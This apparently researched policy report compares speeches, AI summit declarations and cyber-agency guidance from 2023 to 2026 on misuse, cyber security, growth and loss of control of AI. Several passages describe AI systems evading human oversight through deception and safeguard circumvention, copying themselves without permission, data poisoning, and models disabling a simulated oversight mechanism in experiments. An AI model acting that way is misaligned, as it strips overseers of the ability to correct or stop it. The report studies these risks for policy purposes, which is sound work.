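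He then spent about 300 words on misuse, more than on any other topic. His examples included state-sponsored hackers using AI to write malicious code and find weaknesses in systems, and criminals who had used live deepfakes of bank officials on a video call to steal $25 million. He said these were not "distant possibilities". After announcing the institute's new name, he listed its research subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and how AI could "undermine human control". He reported that attacks could get round the safeguards of every model the institute had tested.

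Kyle turned to loss of control late in the speech, after the announcements about crime. He said that the government also had to think about "tomorrow", and that AI agents able to act on their own were beginning to appear. Citing the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, he said that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said that nobody yet knew the full extent of those risks, but that losing control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most kinds of thinking), "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

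Kyle's language here was stronger than Sunak's. Sunak had called the danger unlikely and told people not to lose sleep, whereas Kyle gave no probability and offered no reassurance. Kyle's scattered sentences on loss of control total about 130 words, slightly fewer than Sunak's, but his speech was shorter, so the share rose from about 7% to about 10%. He seems to have used "doomsayers" to mean people who doubt the benefits of AI, since he rejected them in a passage about prosperity and a few minutes later relied on a report led by Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement.

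Kyle's Munich speech still mentioned loss of control, but its new measures all dealt with misuse. He announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory on AI's dual-use scientific capabilities. He also mentioned plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing images of child sexual abuse. For loss of control he offered only the testing already under way, and straight afterwards he assured companies that this testing was neither a barrier to the market nor a "blocker to innovation".

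In 2023 Sunak had promised that the institute would explore every risk "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Kyle kept the extreme risks but said that the institute's scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

A change of audience explains some of the increased attention to misuse, and some of the reduced attention to growth, between the 2023 and 2025 speeches. People at a security conference expect to hear about hackers and hostile states, and would find it odd if a third of a speech were about growth. *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025* (Kyle, 2025), given in the City of London that September, opened instead with how AI could spread wealth to every part of the country.

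### The letter and the headline

On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, to explain the new name. Much of the letter repeats the speech, including, almost word for word, the warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and the admission that nobody knew their full extent. He left out the next two sentences of the speech, which called losing control catastrophic and said that the world must avoid it at all costs.

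Kyle also shortened the description of the institute's work. The letter gave weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples, but no longer included research on how AI could undermine human control. He did tell Onwurah where work on bias had gone, which the speech had not covered, naming a Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on checking that AI systems are trustworthy.

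The letter is milder than the Munich speech, although it gives nearly double the share of its text to risks from the models (about 100 of 550 words, or 18%). Its omission of material from the speech is modest evidence that the government was playing the danger down. A letter to a committee chair has a different purpose from a conference speech, and an official cutting a text by more than half will drop rhetoric first. Those reasons are a weaker explanation for the loss of "undermine human control" from the list of research subjects, because keeping it would have taken only a few more words.

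Some press coverage gave a simpler account. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* (2025) said the new name signalled "a definite shift towards cybersecurity". The article explained that security covers cyber attacks, fraud and weapons, while safety also includes chatbot misinformation and effects on society. It did not mention loss of control, which Kyle had called catastrophic, but it quoted him as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

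The headline also misdescribes what Kyle stressed. His speech covered cyber attacks as one of several forms of misuse, and he gave no advice about patching, access control or supply chains. If the speech marked a pivot, it was towards crime and national security. Only the institute's later research and budgets can show whether its work really stayed the same.

### The heads of the security agencies

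Politicians might have raised loss of control because security officials were briefing them about it, or despite those officials' indifference. Among those officials, Jen Easterly, director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), came closest to taking up the subject in 2023. CyberScoop's *Top US cyber official warns AI may be the ‘most powerful weapon’* (2023) reports that at a security summit in early May she imagined terrorists and criminals with ready-made guides to cyber, chemical and biological weapons. She said that putting speed before security had so far done serious "but not existential" harm, and that AI was different.

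On 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, Easterly responded to it at a news event in Washington. Nextgov's *AI and China are ‘defining challenges of our time,’ CISA director says* (2023) quoted her as saying that when 350 experts warn of human extinction there is "a lot to worry about". But she said she saw the world through three decades of work in intelligence, counterterrorism and cyber security, and the dangers she listed were disinformation, cyber attacks and weapons in the hands of adversaries.

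Her remedies drew on both cyber security and concern about AI catastrophe. She called AI "yet another flavor of technology" that companies had to build with security and safety from the start, which is what CISA was telling all software makers. She also asked the signatories to regulate themselves and to think about how to "slow this down", a request more typical of campaigners against catastrophe than of a cyber agency. She showed some impatience in remarks reported by VOA, the American state broadcaster, saying that if the signatories really believed in the danger, "let's come together and do something about it". She was still urging quick action in November, when she told reporters, according to Fox News, that AI was "too powerful" and moving too fast for companies to leave customers to fix its flaws.

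CISA's specialists Lai and Spring took a cooler tone in a post on the agency's website, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They complained that talk about AI "often swirl[s] with mysticism" when AI is simply a type of software. They thought the wider debate overlooked everyday failings, such as the lack of standard identifiers for flaws in AI systems like those for other software. They called secure design a foundation for other guardrails and safety principles, which makes cyber hygiene a first step towards safety rather than a competing priority. They did not say what further steps to take when a system misbehaves without an attacker.

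In Britain, Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, warned two weeks after the extinction statement that "amid the huge dystopian hype" people might miss the practical steps needed to secure AI (Cameron, 2023, *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*). This reversed the distraction argument, since the neglected subject in her version was cyber hygiene.

Cameron based her argument on the 1990s, when she was a management consultant and engineers assumed that the internet would be benign. Criminals and hostile states were still exploiting flaws from that time, and she wanted AI developers to predict attacks before building their systems. As examples, she said that an attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from, so that certain inputs later produce behaviour the attacker has chosen, and that staff can leak company secrets by typing them into a chatbot. She also observed that even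 the creators of large language models do not fully know what happens inside them, and called this a key safety and security challenge, but did not develop the point. Nor did she give any case of hype causing someone to neglect security. Five months later the NCSC and its partners published their guidelines for secure AI development, so the hype had not stopped that work.

Her successor, Horne (2024), did not mention AI in *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review*. Speaking in December 2024, he discussed Russia, China, ransom-seeking criminals and the widening gap between the threats Britain faced and its defences. He wanted organisations to treat cyber security as a "driver for growth". The government minister Pat McFadden said much the same the following spring, in a speech his department published as *Cyber is a poster child for growth* (2025). By then, British officials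 were linking cyber security to growth at least as readily as to catastrophic risk.

The director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, explicitly discussed loss of control in his annual speech on 16 October 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025). He covered terrorism, Russia, Iran and China before turning to AI as "one last risk". After describing how terrorists and hostile states use AI, and how MI5 uses it to search images and messages, he said MI5 also had to examine a possible future danger from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

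That describes active loss of control, without a human adversary. McCallum hedged as heavily as Sunak had. He said he would choose his words carefully because of "hype and scare-mongering", that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and that he was a technology optimist. He said AI might never "mean" harm, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. The only action he described was for MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be "thinking deeply" about the problem. The Independent (2025) made this sound more advanced, reporting that British spies had "begun work on tackling" the risk of rogue AI.

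McCallum and the cyber chiefs probably differ partly because of their jobs. Cyber agencies protect systems, so they see an AI model as something to defend or a tool that attackers use. MI5 investigates actors who hide what they are doing, and an AI system that evades oversight fits fairly easily into that category. Judging from these speeches, security chiefs mostly left loss of control to politicians in the two years between Sunak's speech and McCallum's.

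The speeches about AI with a full published text, and Kyle's letter, compare as follows.

| Speaker | Cyber hygiene | Misuse | Loss of control | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron, June 2023 | Main subject | Phishing, hostile states | Absent | Economic value of AI and of the security industry |
| Sunak, October 2023 | Absent | Weapons, terrorism, crime | Present, with strong reassurance | About a third |
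| Harris, November 2023 | One line on company promises | Cyber attacks and bioweapons, as threats to humanity | Absent | A few sentences |
| Vance, February 2025 | Absent | Theft and use by hostile states | Absent | Main subject |
| Kyle, Munich, February 2025 | Absent | About a quarter, with new measures | "Catastrophic", with no new measures | About a seventh |
| Kyle, letter, February 2025 | Absent | Weapons, cyber attacks, crime | Present, without "catastrophic" | A few phrases |
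| McCallum, October 2025 | General advice, not about AI | Terrorists and hostile states | Present, with strong reassurance | Absent |

Cameron gave the only speech mainly about cyber hygiene, and she did not mention loss of control. Cyber hygiene may have crowded it out, or she may have left it out because she was a cyber chief talking about cyber security. The politicians hardly mentioned cyber hygiene, so it cannot have crowded out other topics in their speeches. Vance focused on growth and Harris on present harms, and neither mentioned loss of control.

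### Into late 2026

In 2026 the British cyber chiefs' speeches focused on attackers again, and AI was now one of their main subjects. In April Horne spoke of a "perfect storm". According to techUK's *Government reinforces its message that there’s no excuse for failing to address* (2026), his main themes included the unknowns of an AI-powered world, and he pointed to a new international standard for AI security. He also gave a lecture at a defence think tank, and RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports his agency's judgement that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, across critical national infrastructure. He said many serious incidents were still happening because "the fundamentals are not in place".

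Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, gave the agency's first annual lecture on 27 May at Bletchley Park, where the AI Safety Summit had met. She called AI an "unstoppable force" that was becoming more autonomous, according to The Independent's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good* (2026). In the account given by Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*, the danger was other people turning AI into weapons, not loss of control. She proposed building security into new technology, protecting supply chains and replacing passwords with passkeys, which are login keys stored on a user's device. GCHQ also planned to build, within five years, a national defence system in which AI agents would detect attacks on infrastructure.

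In the United States, President Trump's position on AI risk shifted within weeks that autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

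On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Neither "guardrails" nor "bad elements" identifies a danger, so his remarks cannot be classed as being about misuse or loss of control. The limit Vance had set in Paris, that precautions must not cause the United States to lose its lead, stayed the same. The task force was the most concrete step. Trump put an intelligence chief in charge of it, which gave the subject to the security side of government, whatever danger he had in mind.

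## Summit communiqués

A communiqué is the text that governments agree at the end of a summit. It records what all of them would accept, whereas a speech records one politician's choice of emphasis. A danger may be missing from a communiqué because one government objected, or because the host never put it in the draft. The AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each produced at least one such text between 2023 and 2026, all of them political statements without legal force.

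### Bletchley, November 2023

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It opens with two paragraphs on what AI could do for growth, public services and development. In the fourth paragraph, on frontier AI, the signatories wrote that substantial risks may arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. They also saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

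The mild phrase "issues of control" occurs twice, the second time in a passage that encourages developers to explain how they will measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Neither passage describes how control might fail or whether anyone could regain it, so the phrase could cover anything from an unreliable product to a system that resists its operators. This vagueness probably made the text easier to sign, as with the extinction statement five months earlier.

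The Bletchley Declaration mentions cyber security once, alongside biotechnology, as a field in which the signatories were "especially concerned" about frontier AI. They meant the damage that AI could do in that field, and the declaration gives no advice on protecting AI systems from attackers.

The *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which the British government wrote alone, uses blunter language than the declaration. It reports that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". A chair's summary does not need every delegation's consent, which may be why this one uses the term "loss of control". It also reports that some participants went much further than the declaration, suggesting that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it and that AI in critical infrastructure should have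 "an infallible off-switch".

Participants at Bletchley also discussed whether concern about one kind of risk displaces concern about another. According to the summary, they thought that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms, and many wanted governments to tackle both at once. Like the critics of extinction talk, they had in mind competition between frontier risks and bias, disinformation and inequality. Nobody seems to have suggested that cyber security and loss of control might compete with each other for attention.

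In the British government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, together with AI companies, went beyond general concern and supported testing the next generation of models. China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but was not in this group.

### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced separate, quite different texts from heads of government, ministers and companies. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the government texts.

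The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". The declaration, which is roughly 640 words long, did not mention misuse, loss of control or cyber security. An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, covered cooperation between government bodies on the science of AI safety.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were much more specific. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model that helps "non-state actors" develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The next paragraph of their statement covers severe risks from a model's capability or propensity "to evade human oversight, including through safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception". The ministers also included AI systems that copy and adapt themselves without human permission. The paragraph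 describes active loss of control in more detail than any other summit declaration. It takes up about 110 of the statement's roughly 1,600 words, or 7%, the same share Sunak gave the subject in his Royal Society speech.

The ministers mentioned "safety and security" together four times. They said little about security beyond listing resistance to "malicious adversarial attacks" among the criteria for judging a model's risk. This criterion concerns system security but falls well short of advice on cyber hygiene. A section on innovation, about a fifth of the statement, covers industrial growth, public services and access to computing.

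They also planned to identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier AI become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. In the press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government called this the first agreement to develop shared thresholds. It said that China took part in the summit in person, but China is not on the list of signatories. The government gave no reason for this and said only that it looked forward to "continued engagement".

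The companies' text is the only one from the first four summits with practical cyber security measures in it. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, carries the wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations signed first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu. The British government added further names by February 2025. Each signatory promised to:

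- publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the French summit;
- set thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be "intolerable", and explain how it chose them;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold;
- invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased model weights.

The commitments do not mention loss of control by name. A company could set thresholds for biological weapons and cyber attacks but none for models that evade their operators. Still, protecting model weights helps against both theft and loss of control. The commitments include this routine security practice in a text about the most severe risks, which is more consistent with cyber security and loss of control reinforcing each other as policy concerns than with one crowding out the other.

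### Paris, February 2025

The Paris summit's main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. In about 750 words, it lists priorities such as access to AI for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. "Secure" occurs twice, both times in a list of adjectives with "safe" and "trustworthy". "Risks" occurs once, in relation to "information integrity", meaning the spread of false or misleading material. The statement does not mention loss of control or the misuse of AI for weapons or cyber attacks.

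In the 2025 Paris summit statement, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the "voluntary commitments launched there". They did not mention the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to discuss in France.

The Prime Minister of Canada published a list of 60 signatories, including China, India, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused to sign. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association for AI businesses,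 welcomed the refusal and hoped it would preserve the chance to work closely with American partners.

The American government gave no explanation, according to the Law Gazette. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported second-hand in *France’s AI Action Summit* that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vance's speech in Paris, which put opportunity ahead of safety and criticised European regulation, is consistent with that account.

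Britain was objecting to a text that lacked both safety and security, so its explanation does not show that security was displacing safety, although the government wanted more about national security and renamed its AI Safety Institute three days after the summit ended. The British spokesperson also told the BBC that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, including one on cyber security, so that subject had a document separate from the main statement. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) notes that the main statement, like those of earlier summits, covered only civil uses of AI. That limit excluded military questions but would not have prevented a sentence on criminals using AI or on models escaping control.

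Loss of human control was still discussed elsewhere in the city, at some of the roughly 100 side events CSIS counted. The first International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, had come out a week earlier. But CSIS concluded that discussion of safety had moved "much more in the background".

### New Delhi, February 2026

Between the two summits, the leaders of the G7, which includes the United States and Britain, met at Kananaskis in Canada. Their June 2025 statement on AI for prosperity focused on helping public services and small businesses adopt AI, and proposed nothing on loss of control. By contrast, the G7's October 2023 code of conduct for AI developers had asked companies to invest in cyber security and to examine the risk of models copying themselves.

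The New Delhi declaration went in the same direction. Its roughly 800 words do not include "safe", "safety" or "risk", or any reference to misuse or control. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 90 countries as endorsers, including Britain, the United States, China and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

One short section, "Secure and Trusted AI", comes closest to addressing cyber security. The endorsers wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and discussed voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation". They did not mention any attackers, weaknesses or protective practices.

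Seven working groups prepared the summit, and The Sunil Abraham Project's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives the name of the relevant one as "Safe and Trusted AI". The declaration's heading uses "secure" instead of "safe", the same substitution Britain had made in the name of its institute a year earlier. The change came before the final days of negotiation, because the draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, already has the heading and the whole paragraph in their final wording. Despite the new heading, the paragraph contains almost nothing about security.

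Britain and the United States both endorsed this text, probably because it commits them to so little. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The American endorsement came at the end of a week in which an American adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* interprets the endorsement as a possible sign of openness to non-binding cooperation.

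Companies made new promises in New Delhi too. The headline promise, and the first of them according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026), concerned data on how people use AI. After the Seoul summit two years earlier, companies had been expected to have frameworks for intolerable risk within nine months.

The main texts of the four summits compare as follows.

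| Text | Cyber hygiene | Misuse | Loss of control | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Absent | "Intentional misuse", with concern about cyber security and biotechnology | "Issues of control", twice | Opening paragraphs |
| Seoul, leaders | Absent | Absent | Absent | Innovation is one of three goals |
| Seoul, ministers | Resistance to attack, as one criterion | Chemical and biological weapons | A paragraph, about 7% of the text | About a fifth |
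| Seoul, companies | Protection of model weights | Part of risk assessment | Not named | One clause |
| Paris statement | Absent | Absent | Absent | Access, jobs and sustainable growth |
| New Delhi declaration | "Security in AI systems", without measures | Absent | Absent | Main subject |

### Counting the words

The Sunil Abraham Project, an online archive that the Indian internet researcher Sunil Abraham founded in 2025, also tried to measure this change. Its page on the Delhi summit gives keyword counts for what it calls the "major outcome documents" of each summit, but does not list those documents. Mentions of "safe" and "safety" fall from 82 at Bletchley to 38 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. Mentions of "risk" fall from 57 to 26, 1 and 0, while the count for "security" hardly changes.

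For most of the summits, word counts show which documents the project included. The Seoul leaders' declaration and ministerial statement together use "safe" or "safety" 38 times and "risk" 26 times, which matches the project's totals. The project must therefore have left out the companies' commitments and the annex on safety science, which uses "safe" or "safety" another 15 times. For Paris and New Delhi, the main statement alone matches the project's totals for both words.

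The Bletchley counts do not fit this pattern. The declaration uses "safe" or "safety" 15 times and "risk" 18 times, but the table gives 82 and 57. The remaining uses must come from other documents, probably including the long Chair's Summary. The Bletchley column therefore covers several texts, while the Seoul column covers two and the last two columns cover one each. Part of the fall in the counts is due to there being fewer pages.

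A fairer comparison uses only the main declaration of each summit.

| Words counted | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" or "safety", project's count | 82 | 38 | 6 | 0 |
| "Safe" or "safety", main declaration only | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| "Risk", project's count | 57 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| "Risk", main declaration only | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Security", project's count | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
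| "Security", main declaration only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "Catastrophic", "extinction" or "x-risk", project's count | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adjusted for length, the summit texts still show a decline in the use of "safe" and "safety", but it is smaller and comes later than in the project's figures, which suggest a fall of more than half between Bletchley and Seoul. The words appear about 14 times per 1,000 words in the Bletchley text, 19 in the Seoul leaders' text and 8 in the Paris text.

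Keyword searches can mislead even when the right documents are selected. The ministers in Seoul gave loss of control a whole paragraph, in words such as "evade human oversight" and "misalignment", but a search for "catastrophic" or "extinction" finds nothing there. The same search finds one use at Bletchley, in a sentence that covers deliberate as well as unintentional harm and so is only partly about control. Anyone relying on these results would conclude that concern about the worst outcomes vanished within six months, and would get the direction of change wrong for loss of control, the subject that matters most here.

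Some of the matches have nothing to do with AI risk. One of Seoul's 38 is "social safety nets". The two uses of "security" at Bletchley are in "cybersecurity" and "food security". Seoul's ministers used "security" six times, though the project counted three, and one of the six is in the name of the UN Security Council. The project groups "safe" with "safety" but does not group "secure" with "security", which lowers its total for "security". It also records no words beginning with "open" in the New Delhi declaration, which mentions "open-source AI applications".

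The zero counts for New Delhi cover only the summit declaration. India published many other documents, including "AI and Child Safety", which is listed on IndiaAI's *Outcome resources* page. The main finding has independent support from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, which noted in *AI summitry growth beats safety* that the declaration never uses "risk" or "safety".

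### What took the place of safety

Words about security did not become more common as words about safety declined, as they should have if cyber security had pushed safety out of these communiqués. The word "security" appears twice in the first main declaration, not at all in the next two, and twice in the last. Counting "secure" as well raises the total to only two for Paris and four for New Delhi. Cyber hygiene never appeared in a leaders' declaration, so it could not have displaced loss of control there.

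Growth is a far better candidate. "Adoption" and "adopt" occur seven times in the New Delhi declaration, six of them about getting more people and countries to use AI, and never in the Bletchley Declaration. The project's table does not show this change because it has no row for growth, adoption or skills. Ten of its twelve rows are zero for New Delhi, which makes the declaration look empty even though it is full of economic hopes.

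However, "growth" covers two rather different programmes. The Paris statement is mostly about fairness between rich and poor countries, energy and working conditions, and the American government apparently disliked those parts. The investment race took place in separate announcements, such as France's €109 billion of planned investment. The New Delhi statement combines access for poorer countries with economic expansion. A government could have accepted either programme and still kept a sentence on dangerous models.

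Limited room is a weak explanation, because the four main declarations have between about 640 and 1,100 words and had room for one more sentence. Its absence from two successive texts suggests that the hosts did not want it or that some signatories would not accept it. The hosts stated different aims. Sunak's government called a summit on safety, while President Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and India wanted to focus on developing countries' priorities.

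The number of signatories may also have mattered. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU produced the most detailed passage on loss of control, while the statement endorsed by 92 signatories in New Delhi had none. But the 60 signatories in Paris included most of the governments that had accepted the Seoul passage nine months earlier, so size alone cannot explain the change. There were only four summits, each with a different host, and the American president changed partway through, so nobody can separate these causes.

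### The Paris Call, November 2026

Macron returned to the subject on 9 November 2026 with a smaller group of around 50 people, in Paris and online, including heads of government and leaders of the main AI companies. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), Macron said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers.

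The resulting text appears as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and, with the same wording, as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", and describe it as an unprecedented source of economic and social progress. This opening is familiar, but the text then returns to the subject of frontier models and their risks. The signatories argue that the development and effects of these models cross national borders, and that no single state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone.

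Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. They included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts and shutdown mechanisms.

The promise on shutdown is the closest any of these texts comes to a specific safeguard against loss of control. An operator could also use the mechanism to stop a model that an attacker has hijacked. Its value against a misaligned model depends on whether the model would resist or get round it, which needs testing because models have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism in laboratory experiments. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak. It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so the thresholds that ministers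 planned in Seoul are still missing.

### Too much attention or too little

Critics who think the Bletchley and Seoul summits gave too much attention to loss of control usually begin with who attended. Britain limited its summit to about 100 people from some 30 countries, most of which had advanced AI industries. The critics argue that governments lacking computing power, skills and data had more urgent problems than a hypothetical AI escaping its makers' control. The Sunil Abraham Project adds that a safety-first approach can entrench the advantage of the companies and countries already ahead, particularly if it treats openly published models as a hazard.

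The project has an interest of its own, since Abraham is a public policy director at Meta India and a long-standing advocate of open source, and Meta has published the weights of many of its models. It also wrongly attributes to the Seoul Declaration a warning that rigid safety requirements could concentrate AI in well-resourced hands. The complaint about attendance is stronger than the complaint about the text. The Bletchley Declaration gave loss of control two short phrases and also covered bias, privacy, health and sustainable development, so its wording hardly took attention from other problems, though the summit's choice of subject and guests may have.

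Those who think Paris and New Delhi abandoned a necessary task point to the summit series' original aims. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists these as a firmer science of frontier risk, a place for companies to present and improve their safety frameworks, and cooperation on dangers that cross borders. Many who had been enthusiastic at Bletchley thought Paris failed by those measures. The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the statement, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". AI capabilities had grown a great deal since 2023, so on this argument the communiqués gave the danger less attention as it grew.

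The work arguably continued in places better suited to it. Bengio's panel kept publishing its report, and the Paris signatories reaffirmed plans for a UN scientific panel on AI. CSIS found that many companies had kept their Seoul promise to produce safety frameworks, although none presented its framework at the Paris summit.

If communiqués do not change anything, it mattered little that the Bletchley text included the language of risk or that the New Delhi text dropped it. The company commitments are the best evidence that a summit text can have effects, because they set a concrete task and a date, and many companies then did the task. The ministers' plan for shared thresholds also had a date, but no government was accountable for missing it. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

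## Guidance documents

Unlike a communiqué, guidance gives engineers and managers instructions, and its drafters usually have room to add one danger without cutting another. Cyber agencies wrote some of the main documents for organisations that build or run AI systems, while bodies with a wider remit wrote guidance on AI risk in general.

### Advice from the cyber agencies, 2023 to 2025

NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* set the pattern for later advice. CISA (2023) announced them in late November 2023 with the backing of 23 organisations. They are for anyone who provides an AI system, including a company that builds on somebody else's model, and they sort 17 recommendations into four stages:

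- Design: teach staff about threats, work out how an attack might happen, design for security as well as performance, and consider security when choosing a model.
- Development: check suppliers, keep track of models, data and prompts, document them, and manage the engineering shortcuts that fast work leaves behind.
- Deployment: secure the computers, protect the model from theft and tampering, prepare for incidents, test before release, and make the most secure settings the default.
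- Operation: monitor the system's behaviour and inputs, deliver updates securely, and share lessons with others.

Nearly all the adversaries in these recommendations are people, and their typical attacks are prompt injection and data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from. Three passages would also help if the system went wrong without being attacked. Providers should consider the effects on users and wider society if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". If the component can change files or send output to other systems, they should restrict its actions and, where necessary, add fail-safes outside it. When choosing a model, they should consider how well they can align, interpret and explain its outputs.

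None of these passages describes a system working against its operators, and the agencies placed tests for safety or fairness "out of scope". But their reading list includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose heads had signed that statement, contributed to the guidelines. The drafters therefore almost certainly knew the argument about loss of control and left it for others to address.

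In April 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, published more technical advice with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run an AI system somebody else built. They should:

- run the model in a sandbox, an environment isolated from their other systems;
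- inspect imported models for malicious code before using them;
- encrypt sensitive files and restrict who can reach the model's weights;
- log inputs and outputs, and raise automatic alerts;
- hire outside experts to try to break in;
- keep backups that nobody can alter, and patch regularly.

The agencies' stated goals were to keep AI systems confidential, unaltered and available, to fix known vulnerabilities, and to respond to malicious activity. They also told organisations to manage risks "to and from the AI system". "From" could cover a misbehaving model, but the agencies did not develop the idea. They asked operators to watch for abnormal behaviour, and listed shifts in the data and bursts of repeated inputs as possible signs of an attack on the model. Most of their access controls limit which people can reach the model, but the sandbox also limits what the model can reach.

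Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January. The code has 13 principles and builds on the 2023 guidelines. It covers much the same ground, including staff training, supply chains and the secure disposal of old models, but it marks each provision as a requirement ("shall") or a recommendation ("should"). The government planned to submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute as the basis of a global standard.

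Under Principle 4, on human responsibility, developers and operators *should* build in the means for human oversight, and where they rely on oversight to control a risk they *shall* maintain technical measures that make it work. Provision 2.6 limits an AI system's permissions on other systems. Both would help against a system that acted on its own, but DSIT did not give that as a reason. It suggested checking logs for unexpected behaviour "such as due to data drift or data poisoning", so its examples of causes were changing data and attackers. DSIT also called AI security a subset of cyber security.

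### Documents with a wider remit

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024, with just over 200 suggested actions against 12 risks. The risks include information security, harmful bias, false statements that a model presents with confidence, and help with making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but not loss of control. NIST said it had limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and had not considered speculative risks that more advanced systems might bring.

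Two parts of the NIST profile are still relevant to loss of control. One of its 12 risks covers people relying too heavily on AI, which resembles passive loss of control within a single workplace. NIST also asked organisations to set criteria for deactivating a system, which they could apply to a misbehaving model whatever the cause, but it did not ask anyone to test whether a model would resist deactivation.

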